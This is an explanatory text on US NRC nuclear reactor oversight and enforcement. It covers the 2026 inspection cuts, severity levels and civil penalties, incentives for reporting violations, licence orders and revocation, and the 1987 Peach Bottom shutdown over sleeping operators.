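One assumption can decide whether a plant gets extra inspection, so licensees have good reason to dispute it. The NRC uses the best information available at the time and decides without the licensee's further analysis if that takes too long. *Change Notice 24-044* (2024) added a guide to choosing this information. The guide should shorten some disputes, but it can't settle a case where two assumptions are both reasonable.

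The process is also slow. A finding affects a plant's column only after the NRC has made its final decision. The NRC aims to decide within 255 days, more than four times the deadline for an LER, and says complex or high-risk cases can need more time. The Hope Creek decision came 196 days after operators declared the generator inoperable. The licensee must fix the faulty equipment in any case, but the delay postpones the inspection of why the fault arose.

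Human and organisational failures are the hardest to grade. Analysts can estimate how often a pump fails, but they have no good way to estimate how much risk a manager adds by discouraging staff from reporting problems. The NRC therefore looks for patterns across findings of every colour. It identifies a "cross-cutting theme" if a plant has at least 20 findings in a year that involve human performance, or 12 that involve failure to find and fix problems. A single finding in 18 months is enough for a theme if it involves a work environment in which employees are afraid to raise concerns.

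The first two thresholds look very high, given that the 364 lowest-level violations in 2025 average about four per reactor. The new test for minor deficiencies will reduce the number of findings further, and King acknowledges that this may affect the search for patterns. In January the Commission told the staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective method, but the May edition of the manual still uses counts of 20 and 12.

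### The 2026 cut in inspections

King's paper, SECY-26-0014, went to the commissioners on 6 February 2026. It proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year, including reductions the NRC had already made in 2025.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
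| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, corrective action and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The staff mainly argued that plants had improved much more than inspection had shrunk. The yearly number of accident precursors had fallen by about 60% since 2000. There were about half as many scrams a year after 2020 as in the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings above green had been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, although the NRC had also relaxed some of its security thresholds. Routine inspection hours had fallen by only 7% over the whole period. Congress and President Trump had also told the agency to make oversight more efficient.

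The figures for precursors and scrams are good evidence that plants are safer, because they depend little on inspectors' judgement. They are weaker evidence that plants need less inspection, because the fleet improved while the NRC was inspecting it heavily, and the staff conceded that they could not calculate how many hours were enough. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* also calls the comparison with 2000 somewhat misleading. Inspection had risen to nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012, so the proposed total was about 48% below the peak.

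The paper itself warned that inspectors might miss hidden faults without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, that they might be slower to notice early signs of decline, and that regions might apply the more flexible procedures differently. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the new test for minor deficiencies. Crowell cites a staff view that this test, combined with the loss of a team inspection of corrective action programmes, would let problems grow before anyone recorded them.

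The staff wanted to abolish that team inspection, which took place every two years. In ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the corrective action procedure. Twelve were white, but none of those came from the team inspection. Crowell replied that this missed the team's purpose, which was to check whether the licensee's own system for catching problems worked. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, made a similar point about engineering inspections. Most of their findings are green because they look for equipment that is close to failing, not equipment that already has. Marzano feared that so many changes at once could make oversight reactive.

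Both commissioners nevertheless voted for most of the package, including the new test. *Staff Requirements*, by the Commission's acting secretary, Herrera (2026), records that the Commission approved it on 25 March with two main changes. The Commission kept the corrective action team, but with two members instead of four, a narrower scope and a visit every three years. It also reduced the new 175-hour engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years. Chairman Nieh had asked for this change, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Crowell and Marzano had wanted to keep the inspection annual until the NRC had reviewed how well it worked.

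The engineering change cuts the yearly average from 175 hours to about 58, while the team inspection adds back about 35, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. With the staff's other figures unchanged, the total would be about 1,160 hours, a cut of 42% rather than the 38% the NRC announced. The NRC's September 2026 procedure allows the corrective action team 64 to 81 hours per visit, down from the 105 to 121 on Obadina and Siwy's slides.

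The Commission ordered a review of the engineering inspection after 24 months and a broader assessment of how all the regulatory changes work together. It also told staff they could increase inspection again if safety declined significantly. Staff can now make such changes without a Commission vote, and Morgan Lewis notes that the messages informing the commissioners are not always public.

The reviewers will have to be careful when counting green findings, because fewer inspection hours and a stricter test for findings will both reduce the number, even at a plant that is getting worse. Scrams and accident precursors will be more reliable evidence, but they will increase only after the decline has affected the plant.

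## Severity levels and civil penalties

A colour shows how much a licensee's mistake raised the risk of an accident. That works for a badly maintained pump but not for a missing report, which doesn't in itself make core damage more likely. A missing report does harm because the NRC can't inspect or grade a fault it doesn't know about. The NRC therefore gives some violations a severity level instead of a colour, from I (the most serious) to IV, and it can fine the licensee for levels I to III.

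The NRC's Enforcement Policy, first published in 1980, sets out how the agency assigns severity levels and civil penalties. The current version is dated 24 February 2026 and took effect on 27 February (NRC, 2026). Wright attached the full text to his September 2025 vote as NRC chairman, *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*. The Commission approved that text in November 2025 subject to edits, so the final wording may differ in places. The policy states how the NRC intends to act, but it is not a regulation and the Commission can depart from it.

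Most of the 2026 changes concern lost radioactive material, spent fuel storage and individuals, and matter little to reactor licensees. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* also mentions clearer rules on how licensees earn credit against a penalty. The NRC asked for public comments in December 2020, so even this modest revision took more than five years. More changes may follow, because the Commission told its staff to propose any that Executive Order 14300 requires.

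### Which violations get a severity level

Three main kinds of reactor violation leave the colour scale:

- **Violations with actual consequences.** Examples are a release of radioactivity above the limits, a worker's overexposure, core damage or the loss of an important safety barrier.
- **Wilful violations.** The NRC relies on licensees to act honestly, so it may treat a deliberate breach as more serious than the same breach made by accident.
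- **Violations that impede the regulator.** These include missing reports, false or incomplete information, and changes to the plant that the licensee made without a required NRC approval.

The NRC also uses severity levels for a violation with no finding behind it, since there is no deficiency to colour.

"Wilful" includes careless disregard as well as lying. Careless disregard means that someone was unsure whether a requirement existed or applied, knew that going ahead might break it, and went ahead without checking. A shift manager who suspects that a failure is reportable but lets the deadline pass without looking it up could fall into this category, while one who studies the guidelines and misreads them probably would not.

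One event can receive both kinds of grade. If a technician deliberately skips part of a work order and a generator later fails as a result, the NRC can give the skipped work a severity level and the failed generator a colour. The risk estimate may influence the severity level, but neither the severity level nor the fine should influence the colour.

Findings on the colour scale, even red ones, normally carry no fine unless the violation had actual consequences. Their main effect on the licensee is the extra inspections that the Action Matrix prescribes.

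### The four levels

| Level | Actual or possible consequences | Example at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A main safety system can't do its job when an accident or sudden disturbance calls on it |
| II | Significant | The same system would have failed if the plant had needed it |
| III | Moderate | The licensee neither shuts down nor takes the permitted remedial steps when the technical specifications require it |
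| IV | Slight or none, but more than minor | The licensee breaks the rules on reviewing changes to the plant, and the resulting condition is of green significance |

Whether a violation is level I or level II can depend on luck. If a wilful violation left both of a plant's emergency generators unable to run, it would probably be level II if the grid stayed up, and level I if the grid failed and the plant needed them. The policy limits the role of luck elsewhere. When a case very nearly meets one of the policy's examples, and only luck kept it below the limit, the NRC applies the level in that example.

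Wilful violations usually rate at least level III. So do violations in which a supervisor or other licensee official impeded an NRC decision that would probably have been different without the interference. Minor violations rank below level IV and bring no enforcement action. Level IV violations could once lead to a fine, but the NRC ended that in 1992, according to its *History of Enforcement Policy*.

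The policy's examples guide the staff but don't bind them. Crowell (2025), in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, accepted that staff need some discretion but wanted severity tied as closely as possible to the importance of the underlying problem.

### Late, missing and false reports

To grade a missing report, the NRC mainly considers what it would have done if it had received the report, and whether the failure was an honest mistake. The policy's examples fit into a grid:

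| What the NRC would probably have done | Honest mistake | Careless disregard or deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Widened its next scheduled inspection | IV | Usually at least III |
| Reconsidered its position or made a substantial further inquiry | III | II |
| Ordered a shutdown or other immediate action | II | I |

The NRC grades false or incomplete information in much the same way. One level III example is inaccurate information that, had it been accurate, would have led the NRC to "reconsider a regulatory position or undertake a substantial further inquiry". Level I examples include "a deliberate failure to make a required report" when the report would probably have led to a shutdown order.

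Under the policy, the starting point for a licensee that "fails to make a report" under 50.72 or 50.73, the two reactor reporting rules, is a level IV violation. The level rises to III if the missing report concerned a level III violation. Leaving a reporting code off an LER can be a level IV violation if the omission may distort other data, such as a performance indicator. Inaccurate indicator data is a level IV violation if the correct figure would have turned the indicator from green to white, and level III if the correct figure would have turned it yellow or red.

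The grid depends on the NRC's judgement of how it would have reacted to a report it didn't get. A licensee can reasonably argue that the agency would have done little.

The generator that failed a test 30 days after a mechanic assembled it wrongly can illustrate the difference between a late LER and a concealed one.

If nobody at the plant knew about the bad assembly, the NRC would not normally cite the licensee for failing to report it. If engineers found the problem but filed the LER two weeks late, the violation would probably be level IV or minor, because the policy allows the NRC to treat a late report more leniently than a missing one. If engineers knew the facts, the NRC would normally cite the licensee even if they didn't realise that a report was due.

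If a manager files the LER on time but deliberately leaves out the 30 days, the fault seems to have begun on the day of the test, and the NRC has less reason to ask why the check after the repair missed the mistake. This would be a much more serious violation than filing late. It would be level II if the full facts would have led to a substantial inquiry, and level I if they would have led to a shutdown order.

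The NRC generally takes no enforcement action over inaccurate information if the licensee promptly finds and corrects the error before the agency relies on the information or questions it. After that point, the agency normally takes some action even if the licensee corrects the record. If a statement was accurate when the licensee made it but new information later proved it wrong, the NRC normally issues no citation as long as the licensee sends a correction.

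The policy is more lenient on spoken statements, which matters for event notifications because callers often describe an event they don't yet understand. The NRC usually takes no enforcement action over an honest mistake in an unsworn oral statement unless a licensee official gave it significant information. But it may act if the licensee later receives a transcript containing the error and does not correct it in good time.

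### From inspection to penalty

A case can begin with an inspection, an investigation, a report from the licensee or an allegation. At this stage the NRC calls the issue an "apparent violation". Staff discuss it at an enforcement panel, an internal meeting on how to handle the case. In July 2026 the agency added a graded process to save time on these panels, according to NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026).

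Most level IV violations lead to nothing more than an entry in an inspection report. The NRC treats them as non-cited if the licensee has an adequate corrective action programme, records the violation there and restores compliance within a reasonable time. The violation normally must not be wilful, and it must not be a repeat that the NRC, rather than the licensee, found.

If the violation looks like level III or worse, the NRC normally offers the licensee a predecisional enforcement conference, a chance to reply in writing, or both. The conference covers the facts, the causes, any missed chances to catch the problem, and the corrective action. It is usually open to the public. Even if the NRC decides it already knows enough, the licensee can still ask for a conference. Coloured findings have their own regulatory conference instead.

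In cases that might lead to a fine, the licensee and the NRC can also agree to mediation. The talks are confidential, but the NRC normally publishes the settlement as a confirmatory order, whose terms the licensee has accepted. The licensee typically promises wider corrective action than the NRC would have obtained through the ordinary process. Mediation isn't available for coloured findings.

If the NRC concludes that a violation occurred, it issues a notice of violation. The licensee normally has to explain in writing why the violation happened, what it has done, what it still plans to do and when it will be fully back in compliance. It can instead explain why it disputes the violation. For violations at severity levels I to III, the NRC may require the answer under oath.

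The NRC first proposes a fine, and the licensee can pay it, deny the violation or argue for a smaller amount. If the NRC still decides to impose the fine, it issues an order, and the licensee can request a hearing. NRC staff must notify the commissioners of every proposed fine and consult them before taking any action over a level I violation.

### How much the NRC can charge

Congress originally limited a penalty to $100,000 per violation per day (NRC, 2025). Inflation adjustments raised the limit to $372,240 in January 2025. NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) leaves it there for 2026 because the adjustment depends on the consumer price index for October 2025, which a federal shutdown prevented government statisticians from producing.

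The NRC rounds this maximum down to a multiple of $10,000 to get the base amount for a power reactor. The base amount was $360,000 in 2024 (NRC, 2024), and the current maximum gives $370,000. Other licensees pay a fixed fraction of the reactor amount, which the NRC bases mainly on the possible harm and secondarily on the ability to pay. The penalty for a level II violation is 80% of the level I amount, and the penalty for a level III violation is half.

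| Type of licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | $370,000 | $296,000 | $185,000 |
| Uranium conversion plants and makers of fuel from the more sensitive nuclear material | $185,000 | $148,000 | $92,500 |
| Other fuel makers, uranium mills and spent fuel stores | $92,500 | $74,000 | $46,250 |
| Test reactors, waste disposal sites and industrial radiographers | $37,000 | $29,600 | $18,500 |
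| Research reactors, universities and hospitals | $18,500 | $14,800 | $9,250 |

These are starting points. The NRC then considers four questions:

1. Has the licensee had another escalated enforcement action in the past two years, or since the inspection before last if that is longer? A notice for a white finding counts, even if it concerned something unrelated.
2. Does the licensee deserve credit for finding the problem? The NRC skips this question for a first, non-wilful level III violation.
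3. Was the corrective action prompt and comprehensive?
4. Do the circumstances justify a higher or lower figure?

The second question, whether the licensee earns credit for identifying the problem, is often the hardest to answer. A licensee normally earns the credit if it finds the problem before it causes an event, even if it missed earlier chances to do so. When an event reveals the problem, the NRC considers how obvious the problem was, whether the licensee was looking for it, and how much effort the licensee put into finding the cause. When an inspector finds the problem, the licensee can still earn the credit if it could not reasonably have found the problem sooner. The licensee has to make its own case for credit, because the NRC will not investigate the matter for it.

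For corrective action, the licensee has to fix the immediate violation and deal with its causes, including at any of its other plants that might have the same weakness. If it doesn't, it will pay at least the base penalty, whatever its record.

### One missed report, from nothing to $370,000

Suppose engineers discover that a shared defect has disabled both of a reactor's emergency generators. They repair the generators, but a supervisor honestly misreads the rules and decides that nobody needs to tell the NRC. The missed report is discovered months later. The NRC concludes that it would have made a substantial further inquiry if it had received the report, so the violation is level III and the base penalty is $185,000.

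| Escalated action in the past two years? | Who found the missed report? | Good corrective action? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | Yes | None |
| No | Makes no difference | No | $185,000 |
| Yes | The licensee | Yes | None |
| Yes | The licensee | No | $185,000 |
| Yes | The NRC, though the licensee should have | Yes | $185,000 |
| Yes | The NRC, though the licensee should have | No | $370,000 |

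Good corrective action here would mean sending the missing report, finding out why the supervisor misread the rules, and checking earlier decisions for the same mistake. Sending the report and reminding staff to be careful would probably not be enough.

If the supervisor had known that a report was due, the violation would be level II, with a base penalty of $296,000. Doubling that gives $592,000, but the penalty for one violation can't exceed the statutory daily maximum of $372,240. At level I, doubling could add only $2,240 before reaching that limit. Doubling therefore has its full effect only at level III, the least serious of the three levels.

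If a licensee knew about a violation of at least level III and had a clear opportunity to correct it but did not, the NRC can treat each day as a separate violation. It then charges the base amount for the first day and a further sum for some or all of the other days. NRC staff must consult the Commission before doing this.

In an ordinary case, the NRC may also use its discretion to raise the penalty if the licensee has repeated an earlier violation, performed particularly badly or broken a rule to save money. It may lower the penalty if the licensee can't afford it, because the NRC does not want fines to put licensees out of business or leave them too poor to operate safely. When it wants a licensee to stop operating, it uses an order instead of a fine.

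### Enforcement in 2025

The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. Of these, 23 concerned operating reactors, 46 concerned users of nuclear materials and two concerned fuel facilities. The total includes severity-level cases, actions over coloured findings and actions against individuals.

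In 56 of the 71 cases, the NRC issued a notice of violation without a penalty. It proposed penalties in 12 cases, none of them against a reactor licensee and two involving wilful conduct. The penalties totalled $203,400, an average of about $17,000, which is less than a tenth of the base penalty for a level III violation at a reactor.

NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 shows similar figures, with 73 escalated actions, including 14 notices with proposed penalties totalling $188,000. Annual proposed penalties were higher on average from 2021 to 2025, at $311,400, because reactor licensees accounted for a large part of the 2021 total.

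The NRC regards the high share of notices without penalties as a good sign, because it believes most licensees find and correct their own violations. The figures are weak evidence for that, because a licensee with a clean record pays no penalty for a non-wilful level III violation if it corrects the problem well, even if an inspector found the violation. Coloured findings, which account for some of the reactor cases, also seldom carry penalties. To support its view, the NRC would need to count how many of the violations the licensees found themselves.

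### Do penalties discourage candour?

Reporting can expose a licensee to punishment. An LER about equipment that was out of service for longer than the technical specifications allow also documents a violation. If the NRC fined licensees for every violation they disclosed, licensees would have good reason to read the reporting rules narrowly and avoid looking too hard for faults.

The penalty rules mostly avoid discouraging reports, because a licensee clearly does better on fines by reporting a violation than by hiding it. A licensee that reports a non-wilful level III violation and corrects it properly will normally pay no fine. If it hides the violation, it commits a second, wilful one that may be level II or I, and the NRC is unlikely to give it credit for finding a problem it concealed.

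But fines are a small part of the cost of a violation. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, well over twice the maximum fine for one day's violation. A licensee tempted to hide a fault would worry much more about a shutdown, extra inspections and bad publicity than about the fine.

A rough calculation shows how little a single fine may deter concealment. Suppose that reporting a fault would mean a shutdown costing $2 million. If the licensee hides the fault and the NRC finds out, it pays for the same shutdown plus a fine of $372,240. If the NRC never finds out, it pays nothing. On these figures, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 84%:

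2,000,000 ÷ (2,000,000 + 372,240) = 0.84

If the NRC charged the maximum for each of 30 days, the fine would be about $11.2 million and the threshold would fall to 15%. The power to fine by the day therefore deters much more strongly than the normal penalty, if licensees expect the NRC to use it. The multimillion-dollar fine over the Davis-Besse reactor shows that totals can far exceed the base amounts.

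The calculation leaves out other deterrents. Managers who lie to the NRC risk criminal prosecution and a ban from licensed work, normally for up to five years, and the company could lose its licence. But the 2026 cut in routine inspections probably makes discovery less likely.

Credit for self-identification can save a licensee the whole base penalty, but only if the violation is level I or II, if it is wilful, or if the licensee has had another recent escalated action. If a level III violation is not wilful and the licensee has had no other recent escalated action, the credit has no effect, because the NRC considers only the corrective action. The credit is for finding a problem rather than for telling the NRC about it, although a licensee that wants the credit has to show what it found and how.

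Licensees have a stronger incentive to find and fix old design faults that routine tests would be unlikely to reveal. If a licensee finds one through a voluntary review and corrects it properly, the NRC may waive the penalty for a level II or III violation. It may also withhold the notice of violation if the violation has no reasonable link to the licensee's present performance, which normally means that it is at least three years old. The NRC would struggle to find these faults itself, so it loses little by being lenient.

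The NRC does not normally cite licensees for failing to report what they did not know, so they might still see an advantage in not looking for faults. But the underlying violation remains, and if an inspector finds a fault that the licensee should have caught, the licensee can lose its identification credit. The NRC may also count ignored warnings from manufacturers or other plants against it.

The NRC has also begun to relax enforcement of the reporting rules themselves. On 10 February 2026 it issued a memorandum on discretion not to cite "certain violations" of the rules for non-emergency calls, according to NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) of that date. A further memorandum in July covers some violations of the fire protection and telephone reporting rules that involve electrical protection devices. The regulations still require the calls, but a licensee that fails to make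 one covered by the memoranda may not be cited. The Enforcement Policy is stricter about reporting under an older programme of leniency for plants adopting a newer fire protection standard, where the NRC may overlook the fire protection fault but will normally take separate action if the licensee failed to report it.

The first person to notice a fault is often an employee who has no say in whether the company reports it, so the policy also makes it a violation to punish employees for raising safety concerns. If an executive takes part in the decision to punish, the violation is normally level II. It rises to level I if the punishment made other people across the site less willing to speak up, or if the company did nothing meaningful about a complaint the employee had first raised internally.

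## Orders, suspension and revocation

A licensee that is fined can keep running its reactor, but the NRC can also change, suspend or revoke the licence, sometimes even if the licensee has broken no rule. The NRC has seldom ordered an operating reactor to shut down, partly because a licensee that expects such an order has good reason to agree to keep the reactor shut down.

### Grounds for revocation

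Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, which the U.S. Code prints as section 2236 of title 42, lets the NRC revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

- The licensee made a material false statement in its application or in a statement of fact that the NRC required with it. "Material" means that the statement could have influenced the decision.
- The application, a report, a record, an inspection or some other source reveals conditions that would have justified refusing the licence in the first place.
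- The licensee did not build or run the plant as its permit, licence or technical specifications require.
- The licensee broke the Act or an NRC regulation.

The broadest ground for revocation is the discovery of conditions that would have justified refusing the licence, because it doesn't require wrongdoing. Suppose a survey finds, 20 years after a plant opened, that a nearby fault could shake the site much harder than the designers assumed. If the NRC would have refused to license a plant there had it known, it may revoke the licence now, even if the application was honest. The licensee's own LER could supply the evidence, since the Act lists reports among the possible sources.

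The matching regulation, 10 CFR 50.100 (NRC, *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause*), lets the NRC suspend or modify all or part of a licence on much the same grounds, and also for disobeying an NRC order. The NRC could therefore limit a reactor's power without changing the rest of its licence. Part 53, which covers advanced reactors, repeats these grounds almost word for word, according to CustomsMobile's *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses and approvals for cause*.

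Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, the NRC must normally give a licensee written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it before beginning to suspend or revoke its licence. This requirement does not apply if the licensee acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

A reactor's fuel still needs cooling and guarding after the NRC revokes the licence. Section 186 therefore allows the NRC to take back the licensee's enriched uranium and plutonium. The NRC may also enter the plant and run it before going through the usual procedures if doing so is extremely important for public safety or national defence. Under section 188, it can have a plant taken over and operated after revocation if the public needs the electricity. In both cases, the government must pay for using the plant. Congress wrote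 these provisions in 1954, when it was opening nuclear power to private companies.

### How an order works

The NRC changes, suspends or revokes a licence by issuing an order under 10 CFR 2.202 (eCFR, *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order*). The regulation gives this power to the Commission, but senior staff normally issue orders on its behalf. If they need more facts before deciding, they can send a demand for information, which the licensee must answer under oath, normally within 20 days.

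An order must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it, what the NRC proposes to do, and when the order takes effect. The licensee normally has 20 days to admit or deny each charge under oath and to demand a hearing. Other people whom the order might harm can also request a hearing, but they must first show a sufficient stake in the case.

An order can take effect immediately if the NRC finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the violation was wilful. The licensee must then obey while it argues its case. It can ask the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, to lift the immediate effect because the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". This challenge goes as follows:

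1. The licensee explains in detail why the evidence is inadequate and attaches sworn statements or other evidence.
2. NRC staff reply within five days. The presiding officer may hear witnesses in person, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand documents from the other for this purpose.
3. The staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the grounds for the order and the need for immediate effect. The NRC clarified this division of the burden in a rule that NRC (2015) published.
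4. If the staff succeed, the order stays in force and the licensee can still contest it at the full hearing. If they fail, the presiding officer refers the ruling to the Commission, and the order remains in force until the Commission decides otherwise.

The presiding officer cannot suspend the order at any point in this process, so a licensee that the NRC has shut down by mistake could lose weeks of revenue before anyone lifts the order. The rule allows this because wrongly letting a dangerous plant run could do far more harm. But it also makes it very important that the staff's first judgement is sound.

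The NRC can also issue orders against individuals. In January 2006, the agency barred a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant from the nuclear industry for five years, in an order that took effect immediately (NRC, 2015).

Some orders leave the plant running but require new equipment or procedures. If the change is a "backfit", a new requirement for an already licensed plant, the NRC must also follow its backfitting rule unless the licensee consents. The agency must then generally show that the safety gain is substantial and worth the cost, unless the change is needed to keep the plant adequately safe.

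On 30 October 2026 the NRC finalised a faster process for contested hearings on licence applications, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The change will probably make little difference to a licensee fighting an order. In its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC expected enforcement proceedings to be "only minimally impacted".

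### Confirmatory action letters

The NRC can often get the same result with a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has promised to do, such as keeping a reactor shut down until the NRC is satisfied with the repairs. The letter isn't an order, unlike the confirmatory orders that settle some enforcement cases.

| | Order | Confirmatory order | Confirmatory action letter |
|---|---|---|---|
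| Who decides the terms | NRC | NRC, with the licensee's consent | Licensee makes commitments that the NRC accepts |
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Can the licensee demand a hearing? | Yes | No, it gives up that right by consenting | No, because the NRC has imposed nothing |
| If the licensee breaks the terms | The NRC can fine it or act against the licence | The NRC can fine it or act against the licence | The NRC can issue an order |

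A letter is often enough because the reactor has usually stopped already and the NRC only has to decide when it may restart. If the licensee broke its promise, the NRC could issue an immediately effective order the same day, and the licensee would have lost the trust of the people who decide whether its reactor can run. With a letter, the NRC doesn't have to allege a violation or defend its evidence at a hearing, and the licensee avoids a formal statement that its plant is too dangerous to operate, which would alarm investors and neighbours.

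The main disadvantage of a letter is that people outside the company and the NRC have less say, because a letter, unlike an order, does not give those it might harm a chance to request a hearing. Letters also depend on the licensee being honest about whether it has done what it promised, so they suit a company with a broken pump better than one that has misled inspectors.

### Petitions from the public

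Anyone can ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence by filing a petition under 10 CFR 2.206. The petitioner does not need to live near the plant or show any personal stake, but must say what the NRC should do and give the facts that justify it. The executive director passes the petition to the head of the relevant office, who must, within "a reasonable time", either begin the requested proceeding or explain in writing why not.

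If the office head denies the petition, the petitioner cannot appeal to the Commission. The commissioners can review the denial for abuse of discretion on their own initiative within 25 days, and they can extend that period. A petition gives the public a right to a reasoned answer but not to a hearing. It is still useful to someone who thinks an existing order is too mild, because a hearing on that order covers only the issues the NRC specifies in it.

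### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania near the Maryland border. The NRC had known for years that the operators were careless. It fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for staff errors that broke the technical specifications, and in June 1986 it proposed a further $200,000 fine for errors by four licensed operators. Thomas Murley, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, described this history to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988. His testimony is in the same NRC file as Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*.

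In June 1985 an inspector on a night visit saw an operator sitting at the controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to make the inspector think he was. The NRC held an enforcement conference, and Murley said "appropriate personnel action" followed. An NRC assessment covering April 1985 to January 1986 found operators complacent about procedures and managers more concerned with compliance than with the causes of problems.

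None of this revealed how widespread the sleeping was. The NRC learned that from a tip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. Its regional office received the information on 24 March 1987. Over the following days, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), investigators found that control room staff, including supervisors, had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. They also found that managers at every level of the plant either knew and condoned it or should have known.

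In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) told the commissioners that operators had played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, an NRC official testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were once all asleep at the same time.

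On 31 March, a week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company to shut the third reactor within 36 hours. The second was already shut for refuelling and had to stay shut (the first had closed years before). The NRC acted because it could no longer be reasonably sure that the company would run the plant safely, although there had been no accident. It called continued operation "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". The company could not restart either reactor until the regional administrator approved a detailed plan for complying with NRC requirements.

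In May, a company lawyer told Gutierrez, the regional office's lawyer, of a claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector in the control room. The claim had passed through several people by then, and Gutierrez's memo of the call does not establish whether it was true.

Philadelphia Electric submitted its restart plan in August 1987. NRC reviewers could not see a clear connection between the problems, the causes the company had identified and the fixes it proposed. The company also didn't admit in the plan that its senior executives had failed to notice the trouble. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told the executives that the plant would not restart any time soon. An agency spokesman called it the strongest rebuke he had heard Zech give (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987).

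In a later analysis, the NRC put much of the blame on how the company managed people. Shift work was a dead-end career, there were too few staff, and they worked too much overtime. Managers gave operators little feedback, and the company discouraged its quality assurance group from identifying problems with management. Some plant managers knew that operators were inattentive but told neither senior executives nor the NRC.

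The company sent a new corporate plan in November and reorganised in January 1988. It hired a plant manager from the nuclear navy, replaced the plant's whole chain of operations managers and retrained the operators who stayed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that it also bought less comfortable chairs for the control room. According to a memo filed with Stello's paper, by March 1989 the company had replaced managers all the way up to the chief executive, about half of them with outsiders, and begun to promote people for performance instead of seniority.

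The NRC meanwhile fined the company $1.25 million, then a record. It also announced fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 current or former operators, the first time it had fined individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

In his testimony, Murley had set out the steps to restart. Pennsylvania and Maryland officials and the public would comment on the plan, a team would inspect the plant, a panel of NRC managers would judge whether it was ready, and the Commission would review the final decision. The team inspected in February 1989 and found no significant obstacle to restarting. A commissioner who visited in March worried that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months, but the company said it was training capable replacements.

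In April 1989 the Commission voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported. The plant had been shut for two years. The company still had to complete a list of technical items before reaching full power. Murley's restart plan also called for inspectors on site around the clock and for stopping points that the company needed the NRC's permission to pass. In June the plant was still on the NRC's list of reactors that needed close monitoring.

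The shutdown cost the company far more than the $1.25 million fine. At an illustrative $960,000 of revenue a day, a reactor idle for two years loses about $700 million, or 560 times the fine.

### How often the NRC has used these powers

The NRC does not appear ever to have revoked an operating power reactor's licence for cause, though this is based on the lack of any known case, not on an official count. The closest case is probably Indian Point 1 in New York. In 1980 the NRC revoked the owner's authority to operate it, but the reactor had not run since 1974.

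The NRC rarely orders reactors to shut down, but it had done so before Peach Bottom. In March 1979, two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, it ordered five reactors to shut down because of errors in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. After the accident, it ordered the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to stay shut, and that reactor did not restart until 1985.

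Agreement has been at least as important as orders. In July 1988 Murley gave the Commission a list of seven shut reactors that needed its authorisation to restart. Only the two at Peach Bottom were on the list because of a shutdown order. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had shut in 1986 and stayed shut under a confirmatory action letter. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had shut the other four itself in 1985 because of safety problems. The NRC relied on a confirmatory action letter again at Davis-Besse in 2002.

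That list shows that a count of orders would greatly understate the NRC's influence, because a company that shuts its reactor and then needs the agency's approval to restart is in much the same position as one under an order. The list covers only one moment in a bad decade, so the ratio of five reactors to two is not a long-run average.

### Why no event suspends a licence automatically

No reportable event automatically suspends a reactor's licence, but some force the licensee to shut the reactor down. After a shutdown required by the technical specifications, the licensee can normally restart the reactor once it has fixed the problem. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, 10 CFR 50.36 requires the licensee to shut down and wait for the NRC's authorisation before restarting. The licence remains in force even then. A plant in the last column of the Action Matrix will receive a shutdown order,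 but NRC managers must first decide that it belongs there.

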